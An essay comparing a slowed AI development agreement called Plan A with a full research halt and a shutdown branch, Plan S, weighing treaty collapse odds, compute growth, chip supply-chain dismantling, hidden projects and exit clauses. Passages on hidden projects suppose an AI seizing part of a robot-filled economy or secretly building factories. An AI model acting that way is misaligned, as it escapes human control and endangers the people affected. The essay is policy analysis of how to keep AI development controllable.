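The strongest argument for the slowdown is that it might finish the alignment work before the agreement falls apart. One of the scenario's authors gave a 50% chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken by 2040, which is about 6% a year if the risk is constant from 2029. If alignment takes ten years with a lot of help from AI and thirty years without it, the deal would have a little over a 50% chance of holding long enough with that help, and about a 15% chance without it.

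| Yearly risk of collapse | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 53% | 15% |
| 2% | 82% | 55% |

The shorter agreement does better in both rows, and by a wide margin if treaties are fragile. A halt is the better choice only if research by AIs is much less trustworthy than research by people, or if the collapse of a halt is much less dangerous than the collapse of a slowdown. Supporters of a halt generally believe that both conditions hold.

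Some of them also expect the yearly risk to fall. One forum participant hopes that the world will make as much progress towards peace and democracy in the next hundred years as Europe has made since 1926. If the United States and China were eventually on terms like those of France and Germany today, restarting AI development would be much safer. This is possible, but Europe fought the Second World War in that period, so the long-term trend is weak evidence about whether an agreement would survive its first twenty years.

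Plan A also gives governments more reasons to stay in the agreement. Their economies grow quickly, citizens receive payments, and each rise in the ceiling brings better AI. A halt offers only continued use of existing models and access to AI chips, which non-members could not buy. These benefits are smaller, but a halt avoids making countries so dependent on AI that enforcing the agreement would do them too much harm.

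Fear of AI alone may not make governments comply with either agreement. One participant pointed out that two frightened governments would agree on a lower limit, but each would still gain an advantage by secretly exceeding it slightly. Another replied that countries sometimes keep their promises even when they would gain by cheating. Both are probably right, which is why inspections are such a large part of each plan.

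One commenter on the forum post *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* argued that political momentum now favours a halt, and called handing power to AI in little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent". Someone replied that a ban on all AI progress can't last for millennia, so the world would eventually face the same choice again. But a halt has to last only until people know how to proceed safely, and nobody knows whether that will take 15 years or 150.

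### What small-scale research might discover

Plan A publishes algorithm research, while the draft treaty makes much of it a crime. The difference comes largely from disagreement about how quickly researchers with few chips could find something dangerous.

How long the treaty's training limits remain effective depends on how much its research ban slows algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues round Epoch AI's estimate of that progress to a threefold reduction each year in the compute needed for a given capability. At that rate, a training run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, would match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today in a little over four years. This would take more than eight years if the research ban halved the rate of progress, and about 42 if it slowed progress tenfold.

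Progress could also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the invention of the transformer was worth about two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need far less compute, and the inspectors' system of counting chips would then stop working.

The AI Futures Project thinks such breakthroughs are rare and would rather let outsiders see what developers are doing. One of the scenario's authors added that it is probably impossible to solve alignment without improving algorithms as a side effect. This complicates a halt, because methods for understanding how a model thinks, or for training it to be honest, may also make it more capable, and the technical body would have to decide each time whether the research was legal. A forum critic of Plan A answered that the alignment research worth doing is mostly theoretical and needs little compute. If so, a ban would do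 that research little harm, but theory alone has not yet produced a method that works on a real model.

A research ban also gives governments new powers over people. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that tracking researchers and centralising chips could help an authoritarian government, but argue that the present course is worse because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. That is a good argument against racing but a weaker one against Plan A, which also prevents a race and keeps most research public.

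### Plan S and the chip factories

*AI 2040* includes a shutdown branch, Plan S. According to the podcast episode *AI 2040 Plan S Shut It All Down*, the goal is to halt frontier AI research worldwide by 2030. Existing AIs keep running, while American and Chinese auditors work inside each other's projects and track every advanced chip. Computer scientists come to see research on better algorithms the way biologists see human cloning. Progress slows at least tenfold, but the agreement could plausibly collapse within a decade. Kokotajlo said in the forum discussion that his team wrote the alternative branches in less detail and left their endings open, so Plan S is much less thoroughly tested than Plan A.

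One participant objected that Plan S would apparently let chip factories expand and chip designs improve. If the number of AI chips stayed constant but chips improved by 30% a year, the world would have about 14 times as much compute after ten years. If Kokotajlo's guess about how compute affects research speed is right, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would then take three and a half months. After thirty years, the world would have about 2,600 times as much compute, and the explosion would take just over a week. A long halt could therefore end in a race almost as fast as the one that would follow the collapse of Plan A.

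The draft treaty largely avoids this by banning research into better chips and allowing limits on production. That is an advantage over Plan A. If Plan A collapsed in 2040, an explosion lasting only a few days could follow unless the parties destroyed the new data centres. But slowing the race would not necessarily make it safe. The forum post *Plan A by AI 2040* replies to Forethought's warning about accumulated compute that speed may not be the main cause of risk, and that what people know about alignment may matter more. A halt might give the world a few extra months but very little new knowledge.

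One forum participant proposed a more drastic version of the halt, in which governments would dismantle the chip supply chain. They would destroy chips, factories, lithography machines and the equipment used to build those machines. The engineers would move to other jobs so that their shared expertise would gradually disappear.

Some evidence supports the participant's estimate that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years. Another participant cited a Reuters report on China's attempt to build its own advanced lithography machine. Work began around 2019, and a team that included former engineers from ASML, the Dutch manufacturer, completed a prototype in 2025. The government's target for working chips was 2028. That is about nine years with experienced staff and a functioning supply of parts, so more than a decade without them seems reasonable. However, a country that secretly kept one machine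 and its drawings could rebuild much faster.

Even Scher and colleagues don't propose this. They agree that rebuilding might take a country a decade or more, but they believe inspectors can monitor chips well enough that the extra safety isn't clearly worth losing the benefits of existing AI. Supporters of dismantling answer that Plan A would hurt investors too. The participant who proposed dismantling guesses that announcing Plan A would cause a stock market crash 30–50% as large as dismantling would, since Plan A also starts with a complete stop on training. Others thought this understated the difference, because investors would much rather wait ten years for rapid growth than a hundred.

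Kokotajlo called dismantling the supply chain "plausibly as good or better than Plan A", but worried about a hidden project. He imagined a world in 2040 that has learned to live without computers, where talks about restarting AI safely drag on. Meanwhile, a secret project with 100,000 chips has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient since 2030. It is a few years from automating AI research, and nobody else has anything comparable. Under Plan A, the same project would be tiny compared with the legal ones, which would have top-expert-level AI and an enormous amount of compute.

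The participant gave several reasons to worry less about a secret project. If a fifth of its chips failed each year and it couldn't replace them, only about 11,000 would be left after ten years. The participant put the chance that spies would find the project above 70%, and governments that had destroyed their own lithography machines would be very willing to bomb it. Satellites could also detect any factories that a hidden AI built, whereas under Plan A an AI could try to seize part of an economy already full of robots and data centres.

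A hidden project would therefore probably be harder to keep going under a halt than under a slowdown, but more dangerous if it succeeded. Kokotajlo said his team has a model for comparing such cases and that he didn't think the answer was obvious.

### Which agreement has a real exit

An agreement needs a safe way for a country to leave early and a way to end when the work is done. Under the draft treaty, a country can leave with 12 months' notice, during which it must hand over or permanently disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other countries could still attack the project.

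The United States or China seems unlikely to give up its chips because of this clause. Scher and colleagues admit that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on building weapons despite sanctions. They suggest two stronger options, both used in Plan A. Each country could install switches in the other's chips or put its data centres in third countries. These threats might be more believable under a halt. By the late 2030s, a country that enforced Plan A would destroy the machines that do most of the work in its own economy, whereas under a halt it would lose mainly some useful software.

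A halt is harder to end than a slowdown. The draft suggests lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of success over several years and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. A single, globally monitored project would then continue development. But under the halt, researchers could test their methods only on existing or fairly small models, and success with those is weak evidence that the methods would work on far more capable ones. According to the podcast episode, even the people who wrote Plan S suspect that Plan A would come next.

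The participant who criticised Plan S suggested a better way to end the halt. If governments reduced the number of chips during the halt, and hidden chips wore out or were found, development could restart decades later with much less compute than today. The shortage of chips would then limit the speed of an intelligence explosion even if the governments stopped cooperating. This seems more robust than relying on each side to destroy its data centres, though it requires a halt that lasts for decades.

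Plan A has a clearer path to its end than a full halt does, because researchers can test alignment methods on AIs that get closer to superintelligence. But if no method passes, Plan A becomes a halt too. Maintaining a ban at that point would be far harder than maintaining one now, because the world would have about 10,000 times as much compute, much better public algorithms, and top-expert-level AI in use everywhere.

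Governments may not have to choose between Plan A and a full halt when they sign, because Plan A's first six months are already a halt on new training, and both agreements need the same chip counts and much of the same monitoring equipment. The main difference at that point is what happens if the two governments disagree. In the scenario, training resumes in January 2030, but under the draft treaty it stays illegal until both agree to allow it. If the governments are unsure whether people can contain more capable AI, it makes sense to adopt the treaty's rule first. They could still raise the limits later, whereas switching from Plan A to a halt would mean withdrawing models that people had come to depend on.
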